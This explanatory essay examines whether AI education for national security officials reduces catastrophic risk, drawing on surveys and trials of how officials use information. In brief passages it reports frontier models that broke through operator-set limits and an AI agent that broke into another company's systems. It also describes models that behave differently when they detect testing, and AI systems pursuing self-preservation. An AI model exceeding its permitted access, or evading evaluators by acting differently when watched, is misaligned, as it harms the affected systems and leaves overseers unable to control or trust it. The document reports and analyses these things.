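# How better understanding of AI among national security officials could reduce catastrophic risk

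## The claim and the steps it depends on

Efforts to teach national security officials about artificial intelligence (AI) have become common, especially in the United States. Universities run short courses for congressional staff, AI companies brief committees, advocacy groups meet lawmakers individually, and the White House has ordered a curriculum for the defence and intelligence workforce. The people behind these efforts have various goals, including faster adoption of AI. Many also believe that officials who understand AI better will make decisions that make a catastrophe less likely. That belief is plausible, but it depends on many steps between an official attending a class and a war being avoided.

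In this invented case, every step works. A procurement official at a defence ministry takes a two-day course. The instructor runs a program that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs. It labels them correctly until the instructor switches to photographs taken in snow. It then mislabels tanks as lorries, but its confidence score stays at 97%. Fourteen months later, a contractor asks the official to approve software that sorts radar tracks into threats and non-threats. The official remembers the snow photographs and asks where the accuracy figures come from. The contractor produced them with its own simulator, and nobody has tested the software on live radar. The official refuses to approve it until somebody does. If the software had gone into service and labelled an airliner a missile during a standoff between two nuclear powers, it could have started a war.

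A story like this is a rough theory of change, an account of the steps by which an activity should produce an outcome. The term comes from evaluation, the study of whether programmes work. A proper theory of change states every step and the assumption behind it. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026) also advises departments to write down all the reasons a step might not happen in practice.

### Which officials, and what they can decide

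A national security official is a civilian or military officeholder, whether elected, appointed or career, who works on defence, intelligence, foreign policy or homeland security. What a course can achieve depends a good deal on which officials take it.

Senior appointees set policy and can end a company's business with the government. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in defence and intelligence, President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the department's rules on autonomous weapons. He also ordered agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. Career staff draft the rules that appointees sign, and they work out details such as how to test a model. Acquisition officers write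 the requirements, choose the supplier and accept or reject what it delivers. Operators (the pilots, analysts and watch officers who use a system) decide whether to act on its output.

Legislators on security committees decide less often, but their decisions last. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists provisions from one year's defence policy law. Congress ordered a team to assess AI models across the defence department and banned the department from using the Chinese company DeepSeek's systems. The secretary must also give Congress a formal certification before eliminating certain red teams, which attack systems to test them. This requirement resembles the hypothetical official's refusal, but it also binds officials who have never taken a course on AI.

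### The chain of premises

For a briefing, course or exercise to reduce the risk of catastrophe in the way its supporters hope, seven things have to be true.

1. Information reaches the official. Somebody has to get onto the official's calendar, and what they bring has to be accurate.
2. The official's understanding improves, and the improvement lasts. It has to survive for months or years, while the models themselves keep changing.
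3. The official's judgement changes. People can define automation bias (relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants) and still trust the screen in front of them.
4. A relevant decision arises while the official holds the post. Appointees leave, officers rotate, and plenty of officials never face such a decision at all.
5. The decision differs from the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the teaching. If the ministry's testing office would have blocked the radar software anyway, the course changed nothing.
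6. Somebody carries the decision out. A superior can overrule it, and a contractor can find another buyer down the corridor.
7. Risk falls. The decision has to make catastrophe less likely after everyone else has reacted to it, rival governments included.

The claim can be no more probable than its least probable step, and is usually much less probable, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. This affects where effort should go. If almost no trained officials are still in their posts when the important contract comes up, a superb course will have little more effect than a mediocre one.

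Job-training schemes show how a long chain of steps can limit a programme's effect. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss identified fifteen small steps between a scheme for disadvantaged young people and steady employment. The young people have to hear of the training, sign up, keep attending and learn something; then jobs have to exist, employers have to hire them, and they have to stay. Steps repeatedly failed in practice, so even the best schemes raised employment by only about 5 to 10 percent. In one celebrated San Diego programme, about 6 percent more of the participants than of the control group had work after two years, and some of that difference had faded by the fifth. The effect of an AI course for national security officials would be harder to measure, because evaluators can count people in work but not the wars that a course prevented.

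Weiss's second doubt was about the diagnosis. Young people may lack jobs because the local economy has none to offer, in which case lessons in punctuality will not help much. Similarly, an acquisition officer may fully understand what could go wrong with an untested system but approve it because a superior wants it by the end of the quarter. Concern about AI risk already seems common. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and found that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. If the problem is pressure and incentives, premises 1 to 3 can all hold and premise 5 will still fail.

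The chain of steps is a bit less fragile than the list makes it look, though. A programme may train hundreds of people and still succeed if only a handful of them ever face an important decision. Staff turnover also matters less when an official gets a rule, such as a testing requirement, written into law or a standard contract, because the next officer has to follow it too.

If an earlier premise fails, the programme has mostly wasted time and money, but a failure of premise 7 could mean the teaching has done harm. For instance, officials who understand what AI can do might hurry to deploy it before a rival does.

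### Four channels to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or lasting loss of human control, from war, misuse of AI or AI acting against human intentions. Other definitions differ. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, classifies crises by whether governments can cope. It defines a catastrophe as a crisis that demands the highest level of state response and at first exceeds it, so a nationwide financial meltdown would count. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. The primer separates the two on the grounds that arguments about extinction were distracting practitioners from nearer dangers.

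Understanding could affect these risks through four channels:

- Policy decisions set the rules for AI companies, exports and weapons, and so bear on misuse, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help, and on loss of control, where an AI system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it.
- Procurement settles which systems armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and on what proof, which bears on accidents in weapons and command systems and on loss of control inside the government's own networks.
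- Use in operations is where commanders and analysts decide how far to trust a system's advice, and there a mistaken strike or a false warning can start a war or widen one.
- Crisis behaviour covers what leaders do in the hours when a rival's moves, or an AI incident that nobody yet understands, press them to act, and the catastrophe in view is above all nuclear war.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula familiar from security work, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat is who might do harm and with what means, vulnerability is where systems and institutions are weak, and consequence is how bad the result would be. The channels fit the formula roughly. Policy can reduce all three factors, procurement and operations mostly reduce vulnerability, and calm behaviour in a crisis limits the consequence. Nobody can put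 real numbers into the formula, but it is somewhat encouraging that a large enough cut in any one factor lowers the total risk. The probabilities in the chain of premises also multiply, so one weak premise weakens the whole argument.

### Who has made the case

Horowitz and Kahn (2020) made an early version of the claim in *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom*, written in response to a call for ideas from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They observed that the people deciding how to fund and use AI would mostly be policymakers without technical training. They argued that such leaders do not know what questions to ask, cannot tell which of their problems AI might solve, and may be overconfident about what is feasible. This could lead to deployments with more errors and accidents than necessary. As an example from outside defence, they cited New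 York's city council, which voted in 2017 for a task force on the algorithms the city used. One member complained of not knowing what the algorithms were or how they worked.

This argument rests on plausibility, since Horowitz and Kahn gave no example of an official who made a different decision because of training. They were mostly concerned with harm from botched AI deployments. They also wanted officials to learn about AI so that the United States would adopt it sooner and keep its lead.

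Four years later, a CNAS primer made catastrophe central to the argument. CNAS argued that public debate had split between present harms such as bias and speculation about extinction, and that security practitioners were overlooking the risks in between: AI-assisted biological weapons, financial collapse set off by AI trading, and an accidental exchange of weapons caused by automated command systems. In June 2024 it judged that AI did not yet change any of these risks much, at least not obviously. By April 2026, however, Anthropic was keeping a model called Mythos Preview from public release because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). That makes the 2024 judgement look dated and strengthens the case for informing officials. But CNAS's case, too, was partly competitive,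 since it expected a better grasp of large-scale risks to help America "forge ahead with greater confidence".

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet from May 2026, words the claim most boldly. It presents government capacity to understand AI as necessary for all its other recommendations: "None of what follows works without baseline capacity." The booklet is part of a project that drew on workshops with over 300 people. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, funded the project and helped run it. The booklet also lists questions for officials to ask anyone proposing a policy, including what evidence would change the proposer's mind and whether that evidence will arrive while there is still time to act.

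However, "capacity" in the booklet is broader than an official's understanding. It means testing laboratories, hiring and experts on call in an emergency. An agency could have all of these under a director who knows very little about AI, or none of them under a well-briefed one. So the booklet only partly supports the claim about individual officials.

Governments have made some of this teaching compulsory, mostly in the United States. In the defence act for fiscal year 2020, Congress required an AI education strategy for military personnel. The act for 2026 gave the defence department a year, until 18 December 2026, to add AI to cybersecurity training for troops and civilian staff, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025). The White House directive contains the broadest requirement, giving intelligence and defence chiefs 120 days from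 5 June 2026 to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum" on the capabilities and limitations of current AI.

The directive's main purpose is speed. It calls for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to reach national security staff "without delay". It also demands rigorous testing, but it sets no measure of whether anyone has learned anything from the curriculum. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* describes a stricter clause in a House draft of the next defence act. People in critical purchasing jobs would have to demonstrate their proficiency, including AI literacy, and the department could not accept a completed course as sufficient proof. Its drafters evidently doubted that premise 2 follows from premise 1.

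### What the programmes do

Courses run from a few hours to several weeks and teach the basics. Stanford University's *AI boot camp for policymakers*, for example, brought together 25 congressional staff members from both parties for three days. Horowitz and Kahn wanted such courses to include some simple coding, real cases of success and failure, and practice resisting automation bias.

A briefing is shorter, often a single meeting on a single subject. In the one Axios reported, OpenAI and Anthropic explained their new cyber-capable models to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians in about half a year on behalf of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Just under a third of them sat in the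 Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which have no power over defence, so premise 4 looks doubtful for those members. In the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti gave the group's own tally of results: over 200 parliamentarians briefed, more than 110 UK lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, and two debates in the House of Lords. These results are signs that information arrived and that some people took a public position, but several steps remain between them and a decision that somebody carried out.

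Fellowships place a technically trained person in an official's office, so the official can ask someone instead of having to remember. Horowitz and Kahn recommended at least one such person on every senior leader's staff, but doubted this would be enough as more decisions involved AI. Demonstrations let officials watch a model find a flaw in real software or give a wrong answer with complete confidence, as with the snow photographs in the invented course.

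Wargames and tabletop exercises let officials rehearse decisions by putting them in a made-up emergency and making them choose what to do. The council of US federal security chiefs was preparing its second governmentwide tabletop in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*, to practise responding to incidents together. Unlike a lecture, an exercise lets the organisers watch what officials choose and compare it with what they said they had learned.

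## What it means for an official to understand AI

The chain of premises assumes that teaching improves an official's understanding of AI, but people use "understanding" to mean different things. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that let people deploy AI in an informed way and become aware of its opportunities and risks. An official could easily have the awareness without the skills, and a course that supplies only awareness may not help at all with the decision the official eventually faces.

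### Five kinds of understanding

At least five kinds are worth separating:

- Awareness is knowing that a risk exists, for example that a model could help someone build a biological weapon.
- Factual knowledge covers how developers train models and how models fail.
- Calibrated judgement means that an official's confidence about what AI can do, and how fast it is improving, matches how often the official turns out to be right.
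- Skill is the ability to use a particular system well, which includes noticing when its output is wrong.
- Institutional capacity belongs to an organisation. A ministry has it if its own staff can test a supplier's claims without taking the supplier's word for anything.

An official can agree with a view about AI without understanding AI, but people often count agreement as understanding. They say an official "gets it" when the official shares their view, perhaps that advanced AI will probably escape human control, or that America has to build it first. The official may have been convinced by a good argument or may have picked up the view from a persuasive colleague. ControlAI's tally of lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a security threat, for example, measures agreement. Those lawmakers may also have learned about AI, but the tally doesn't measure what they learned.

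An official who is alarmed about AI may still be unable to interpret a test report. Suppose a legislator gives worried speeches about rogue AI, and a company sends the legislator's committee a report in which a new model completed none of 40 hacking tasks. Despite having plenty of awareness, the legislator is relieved and would approve the model. A reader with more factual knowledge would check how many attempts the testers allowed and what tools they gave the model, and would find on page 31 that it had one attempt per task and no way to run code.

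Technical knowledge of AI doesn't guarantee familiarity with basic AI safety concepts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. All of them reported knowing at least a little about machine learning algorithms, yet a third had at most heard of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The AI safety researchers in the sample knew these ideas better but rated themselves slightly lower on machine learning. Only about a tenth of the people emailed replied, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a machine learning expert hired to advise an agency on loss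 of control may never have read about it.

Calibrated judgement can also lag behind knowledge. An official who earned a doctorate in machine learning in 2014 might explain the mathematics perfectly but still assume when planning that AI can't find flaws in real software, because it couldn't then. Skill is narrower than either knowledge or judgement. Verí (2026) points out in *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of tests and questionnaires, that a person may safely supervise an AI agent (a model that takes actions using software tools) by following a familiar routine, without being able to explain how the model is built. That person may not know how to supervise a different agent when the agency replaces the first one.

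The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an exercise that went badly because participants expected someone else to have the necessary understanding. Industry participants kept looking to the government side to use powerful AI tools decisively. The government participants replied that industry had the experts, and that the tools were unfamiliar and untrustworthy. In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security (2025) judged that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that government was trying to catch up. Government has since caught up somewhat. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, is to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. An official who relies on those evaluations benefits from them without learning much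 about AI.

Finally, an official can know the arguments about AI risk without agreeing with them. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes a line from the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Whoever drafted that had heard of alignment and had weighed its risks against those of moving too slowly. President Trump is a less clear case. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said he had none and that his concern was failing to "win AI" (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). Someone who knew every argument about extinction and found them weak could give the same answer, so a briefer who put it down to ignorance might be wrong.

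Field's survey suggests that knowledge and opinion are loosely related. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Learning about the problem may have changed some minds, or people who were already worried may have read more about it. Field also gave everyone a short passage to read, either one of three warnings or a magazine article that never mentioned existential risk, and their opinions barely changed. Only 87 people remained by that stage, split among four texts, so the survey would probably have missed a small effect.

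### Why asking people isn't enough

Asking participants how much they now understand seems to be a poor guide to whether a course worked, though it is the easiest way to check. Verí pooled three studies that gave the same people both a self-rating questionnaire and a test of AI knowledge. The correlation between the two was 0.055, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. At that value, self-ratings would account for about 0.3 percent of the variation in test scores. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.047 to 0.156, so the true correlation could be zero.

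AI knowledge can be measured. In one of the three studies, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), test scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on another knowledge test and at only 0.04 with self-ratings. However, all three studies came from a single research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, and the largest reported a correlation and a significance figure that are inconsistent with each other. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 288 teachers, found somewhat higher correlations, from 0.07 to 0.24, between particular parts of a questionnaire and a test. None of these samples consisted of security officials. It would be surprising if officials were much better at rating themselves, but nobody in this literature has checked.

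Some questionnaires do better. Verí describes one that asks about habits, such as whether people verify an AI system's claims. People who scored higher also checked facts more accurately with a chatbot's help. So after a course, it may be more useful to ask officials what they do when a model gives them a figure than to ask how well they understand AI.

Verí found no validated test of whether an individual can supervise an AI agent across a whole job. This is the skill most closely related to loss of control, and it involves giving the agent only the permissions it needs, noticing when new facts have made its plan obsolete, and asking for evidence when it reports that it has finished. The nearest thing to such a test came from a US Navy robotics training programme, where researchers learned more about applied ability from a task that simulated the real job than from general tests.

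### Which ideas matter for which decisions

No official needs all of this. A watch officer mostly needs skill and a good sense of when one particular system fails, while a legislator needs neither. But a few technical ideas bear directly on decisions that could prevent or cause a catastrophe.

An official who understands AI knows how training differs from programming. Programmers write ordinary software as instructions, so when it misbehaves they can usually find the faulty line and change it. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on examples and feedback. Nobody writes out the resulting behaviour, and often nobody can say why the model did a particular thing. This matters to people who draft contracts, because a supplier may be unable to meet a clause that requires it to fix any fault within 48 hours.

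Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give an example from intelligence work. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies disinformation, found that a web archive used to train many models held 37 English-language items from a pro-Kremlin network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The lab also got a major open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to reproduce a Russian state-media article about biological laboratories almost word for word. Blocking the website doesn't remove text that a model has already learned. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think only expensive retraining would.

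A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intended, and this can happen without any enemy being involved. In July and August 2026, several frontier models working with some autonomy broke through the limits their operators had set and acted against real computer systems. Officials who decide what an agent may access need to understand misalignment, and so do those who would handle a crisis. If they have never heard of it and find an intruder in a defence network, they will look for a foreign government behind the intrusion.

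An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Success at a task shows that the model has the ability, but failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers set the task badly. Bad instructions can also make a model look disobedient when it roughly followed the prompt. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues raise this possibility about the summer's incidents and ask what instructions the test prompts contained. Anyone who approves a release or a purchase because of a test result needs to know at least this much, and buyers need to know much more.

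Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this because engineers had programmed them to recognise an emissions test. A model can learn to do it during training without anybody intending it, perhaps recognising a test by clues such as an oddly neat scenario. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially of what the system would do when the stakes are real. An official who knows this might insist on monitoring the system after deployment as well as testing it before.

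The rate of AI progress determines how long any of these judgements stays valid. A ministry that takes six years to buy a system is implicitly making a forecast about AI. Such forecasts have become much shorter. Field cites two earlier surveys in which the median expert expected AI to match or overtake humans in about 2060. When the Institute for Security and Technology asked security practitioners in 2026 about AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, their median answer was 2032. The questions and respondents differed, so not all of the gap reflects people changing their minds, but some of the practitioners said their forecasts had shortened within the past few months.

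### What security practitioners told the Institute for Security and Technology

The Institute for Security and Technology's survey gives the fullest picture available of what American security practitioners think about advanced AI. The survey grew out of a suspicion that practitioners and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about risk, as Mariami Tkeshelashvili, later its lead author, said in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people, 16 of them in interviews, completed a questionnaire of more than 70 questions. Eighty-seven percent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

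| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Arrival of human-level AI | Median 2032; 80% of respondents expected it by 2035 |
| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |
| Highest chance of catastrophe worth accepting for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |
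| Top three threats from AI to US security | Misuse by adversaries (72%), automated disinformation (51%) |
| Biggest gaps in defending against AI threats | Speed of response (59%), laws and regulation (48%), public-private coordination (38%) |
| Speed of AI development against safety | 38% balanced, 32% towards safety, 29% towards speed |
| Decisions to use nuclear weapons | 96% said humans must make them |

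The median answer was 33 percent, but respondents disagreed widely, with answers clustered at both ends of the range. They gave much lower odds to a catastrophe, even over a longer period, so they seem to think that AI could escape human control without killing millions.

These odds depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. The institute's question required ten million deaths. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes a survey in which economic losses above $100 billion were enough. The 272 AI experts in that survey, from 37 countries, gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

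The institute's headline figure was that 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit, but this covers only the 56 people who gave usable answers about both the risk and their limit. Among them, 45 percent put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16 percent put it in the same range, and 39 percent put it in a lower one. So of the 111 people who took the survey, about 34 were at or over their limit, and about 25 of those were clearly over it. Many of the others declined to name a limit, which is reasonable because the question is a strange one.

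Even people close to the survey have misread its numbers. The institute's press release said that 33 percent of respondents "expected" AI to move beyond human control within ten years, but 33 percent was the median probability respondents gave. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, although the median was only one in three. A biosecurity adviser at the same event said that 70 percent thought AI was already meaningfully raising the risk of biological weapons. Only 33 percent thought so, and another 37 percent expected it within two or three years, in a section that 25 people answered. All three mistakes made the results sound more alarming, and a busy official is more likely to hear the summary than to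 read the 90-page report.

The open answers are more useful for designing a course, because the institute asked what the biggest gap was in the security community's understanding of AI. Many respondents named missing expertise, especially among senior officials. They thought this left the government dependent on the companies selling it AI, with "no independent capacity for evaluation" and little ability to tell marketing from fact. Some worried that companies could use that dependence to shape policy for profit. Briefings by AI companies, like the one OpenAI and Anthropic gave House staff, can add to the problem. The staff may well learn something true and important, but they also come to rely a little more on the companies they're supposed to oversee.

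Respondents also saw officials both underestimating and overestimating AI. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote, and others agreed that the community underestimates the pace of change. Another said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and soon, but underestimate how hard it is to fit into military equipment. If both views are right, a course that only makes officials more impressed by AI will improve some officials' judgement and worsen others', so teachers would first have to find out what each official believes.

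### How far the survey can be trusted

The respondents were not typical officials. More than 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. The institute found them through professional networks and other participants, sending 350 invitations and paying $150 for each completed survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this method probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important issue. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the people a course is meant for, such as an acquisition officer who has never thought about loss of control. It is even weaker evidence about officials in Beijing or London, because everyone in the sample was based in the United States.

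The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey and was a partner in it, also has a position. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, called the results "a wake up call for policymakers" and asked at the launch event for talks with China and better cyber defences for small utilities. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and the report includes answers unwelcome to the funder, including from people who think human-level AI is a useless idea for policy. Still, a funder with different worries might have asked fewer questions about catastrophe and more about other issues, such as the risks of adopting AI too slowly.

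The survey's timing, however, probably lowered the numbers. It closed just before the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, in which an AI agent broke into another company's systems, and the same people might well have given higher numbers in August.

The more basic limit is that opinions aren't a test of knowledge. Most respondents said they were familiar with advanced AI concepts, but the research Verí pooled gives little reason to rely on self-ratings. The questionnaire did contain one accidental test. Respondents had to give the years by which an event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The years can't get earlier as the probability rises, yet 17 of the 111 people gave years that were out of order, and the analysts had to discard parts of their forecasts. Two more had evidently listed theirs in reverse. Some of them may just have been rushing through a long form, but it's a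 small sign that experienced people who work on AI can struggle to express uncertainty, which is much of what calibrated judgement requires.

The open-ended answers about missing expertise have a similar weakness, because they are mostly specialists' opinions of their colleagues, and nobody tested what the leaders knew. The specialists may be right, since they work with these people every day, but specialists in any field tend to think their leaders know too little about it.

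### The gap between judgement and action

In the foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, argue that the security community has already "largely gotten right" what the danger of AI is, but that institutions haven't acted on that judgement. They call this gap "the finding underneath all other findings".

The survey didn't find this gap directly, because it measured opinions, not actions. The foreword infers the gap by comparing those opinions with the state of government, such as its lack of independent testing. The comparison is reasonable, because respondents rated testing and evaluation as the most effective protection against catastrophe and also said the government can't do it properly. But the data don't establish that the verdict is right, since respondents disagreed widely about the odds of losing control of AI and how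 much risk to accept.

If the gap is real, whether more teaching would help depends on what causes the gap. Pressure and incentives may be stopping officials who already understand the problem, in which case more teaching would change little. Or the people who understand may be advisers and former officials, while those who sign the contracts and set the budgets have never had the problem explained to them. Teaching could then help a lot, but only if it reaches those who sign the contracts and set the budgets. The survey can't settle this because the report doesn't separate the answers of current decision-makers from those of advisers and former officials. The open answers give some support to both explanations. Respondents complained about senior officials' lack of expertise, and also about slow procurement and a culture with almost no tolerance for failure.

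## What experiments show about informing officials

Randomised trials can show whether teaching officials improves their decisions, which opinion surveys can't. Researchers randomly choose which officials get a lesson, then compare them with the officials who didn't get it. Theories of lobbying and legislative committees assume that information affects which proposals legislators support, but Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, pointed out that there was little direct evidence for this. The most informative trials, on tax letters, school programmes and general forecasting, test whether teaching changes officials' judgement and choices, but most of them don't involve AI.

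### How researchers score confidence

A well-calibrated official who feels 90 percent sure should be right about nine times in ten. A single judgement can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because a false 90 percent claim may be the one in ten expected to be wrong. Researchers therefore collect many judgements, group the claims people were 90 percent sure of, and count how many were true.

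The Brier score measures how accurate a person's probability estimates are. Each claim is assigned a value of 1 if it was true and 0 if it was false. The score is the average squared difference between the probabilities the person gave and these values, so lower is better.

Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 90 percent to each of ten claims, and six are true. Her score is her average penalty, so lower is better. The penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each true claim and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each false one, which gives her a score of (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Someone who admits to knowing nothing and answers 50 percent every time always scores 0.25, so her overconfidence made her do worse than that. If she had said 60 percent every time, the penalties would have been 0.16 for each true claim and 0.36 for each false one, for a score of 0.24. She would have been well calibrated,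 but to do much better than 0.24 she would have to know which six claims were true.

### Overconfidence among security officials

Real officials make the same mistake as this analyst. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) gathered 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials studying at four military schools, one each in Canada, Norway and the United States and one run by NATO. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. In most classes, over 90 percent of students took part. Each survey had 30 to 40 questions, such as how likely it was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

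Statements that the officials rated 90 percent likely were true 58 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them would have done better by rating every statement 50 percent likely. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated likelier were true more often, but 96 percent of them would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer. They were about as overconfident as 775 people from an online crowdsourcing site who took one of the same surveys, so a career in security doesn't seem to have reduced their overconfidence.

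Friedman also found that officials lean towards believing whatever statement they are considering. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average total was 110 percent, and 244 pairs had totals above 100.

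This bias could matter a lot in an AI incident. A watch officer who asks how likely it is that a foreign government is behind an intrusion will probably get too high an estimate, and so will one who asks the same about a runaway AI agent. Friedman's remedy is to make analysts consider several explanations at once and divide the probability among them. In 2002 American analysts concentrated on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons and decided that its imported aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, when they were actually for conventional rockets.

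The biggest limitation is that these were quick survey answers, not decisions at work. Officials presumably try harder when a decision is real, and they have colleagues and files to consult. Studies of real intelligence work have produced conflicting results. Friedman reports that David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found the analysts underconfident rather than overconfident. He argues that quick judgments still matter because first impressions influence later analysis and leaders often act on intuition, as George W. Bush's administration did when it assumed that it could easily stabilise Iraq. That seems right for senior appointees and for anyone in a crisis, but it is less convincing for a testing office that spends eight months examining one system.

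### Two minutes of training

Friedman randomly chose some officials to read a short explanation before they started the survey. They read that earlier participants had been overconfident, saw a chart of the errors, and learned that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. They spent an average of two minutes on the explanation. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't read it.

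The difference is statistically significant, and the lesson cost almost nothing. But the trained officials still scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent to every question. The lesson closed only about two-fifths of the gap between untrained officials' scores and 0.25.

Greater caution accounted for 91 percent of the improvement. The officials got hardly any better at telling true statements from false ones, and mostly moved their answers towards 50 percent. That helps people who are overconfident, but it would hurt people like the Canadian analysts, who already gave too little weight to what they knew. The lesson also came immediately before the test and described the mistake that the test would measure. An official who learns to say 60 percent instead of 90 about a supplier's claim might well ask for more testing before buying, but this is a guess, because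 nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to buy anything.

### What mayors did with research findings

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Brazil that tested whether informing mayors changed what their governments did. From 1,818 mayors attending a convention before their terms began, the researchers randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described several trials in which such letters had increased tax revenue, and gave the mayors a printed summary. Callers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later.

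In the control group, 32 percent of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised that by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 21 points, so the true effect could be very small. This estimate applies only to the mayors who attended, who were 37.9 percent of those invited. Averaged over everyone invited, the effect was about 4 points. That is still a good result for a 45-minute session, but it would have been much better if more mayors had attended.

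Hjort and colleagues can't be sure why the session worked. Some mayors may not have known about reminder letters, and a bare recommendation might have persuaded them just as well as the research did. But beliefs about the letters' effect also changed. When the callers asked how much the letters increase tax payments, the mayors who had attended and their tax officials gave answers about 20 percent closer to the research figure than the control group's.

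In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores, then showed most of them what a real trial had found. On average, the officials moved about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the trial's result, though about a quarter didn't move at all. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but not by enough. A Colombian study had about eleven times as many participants as a Jamaican one, but they gave it only about 1.8 times the weight.

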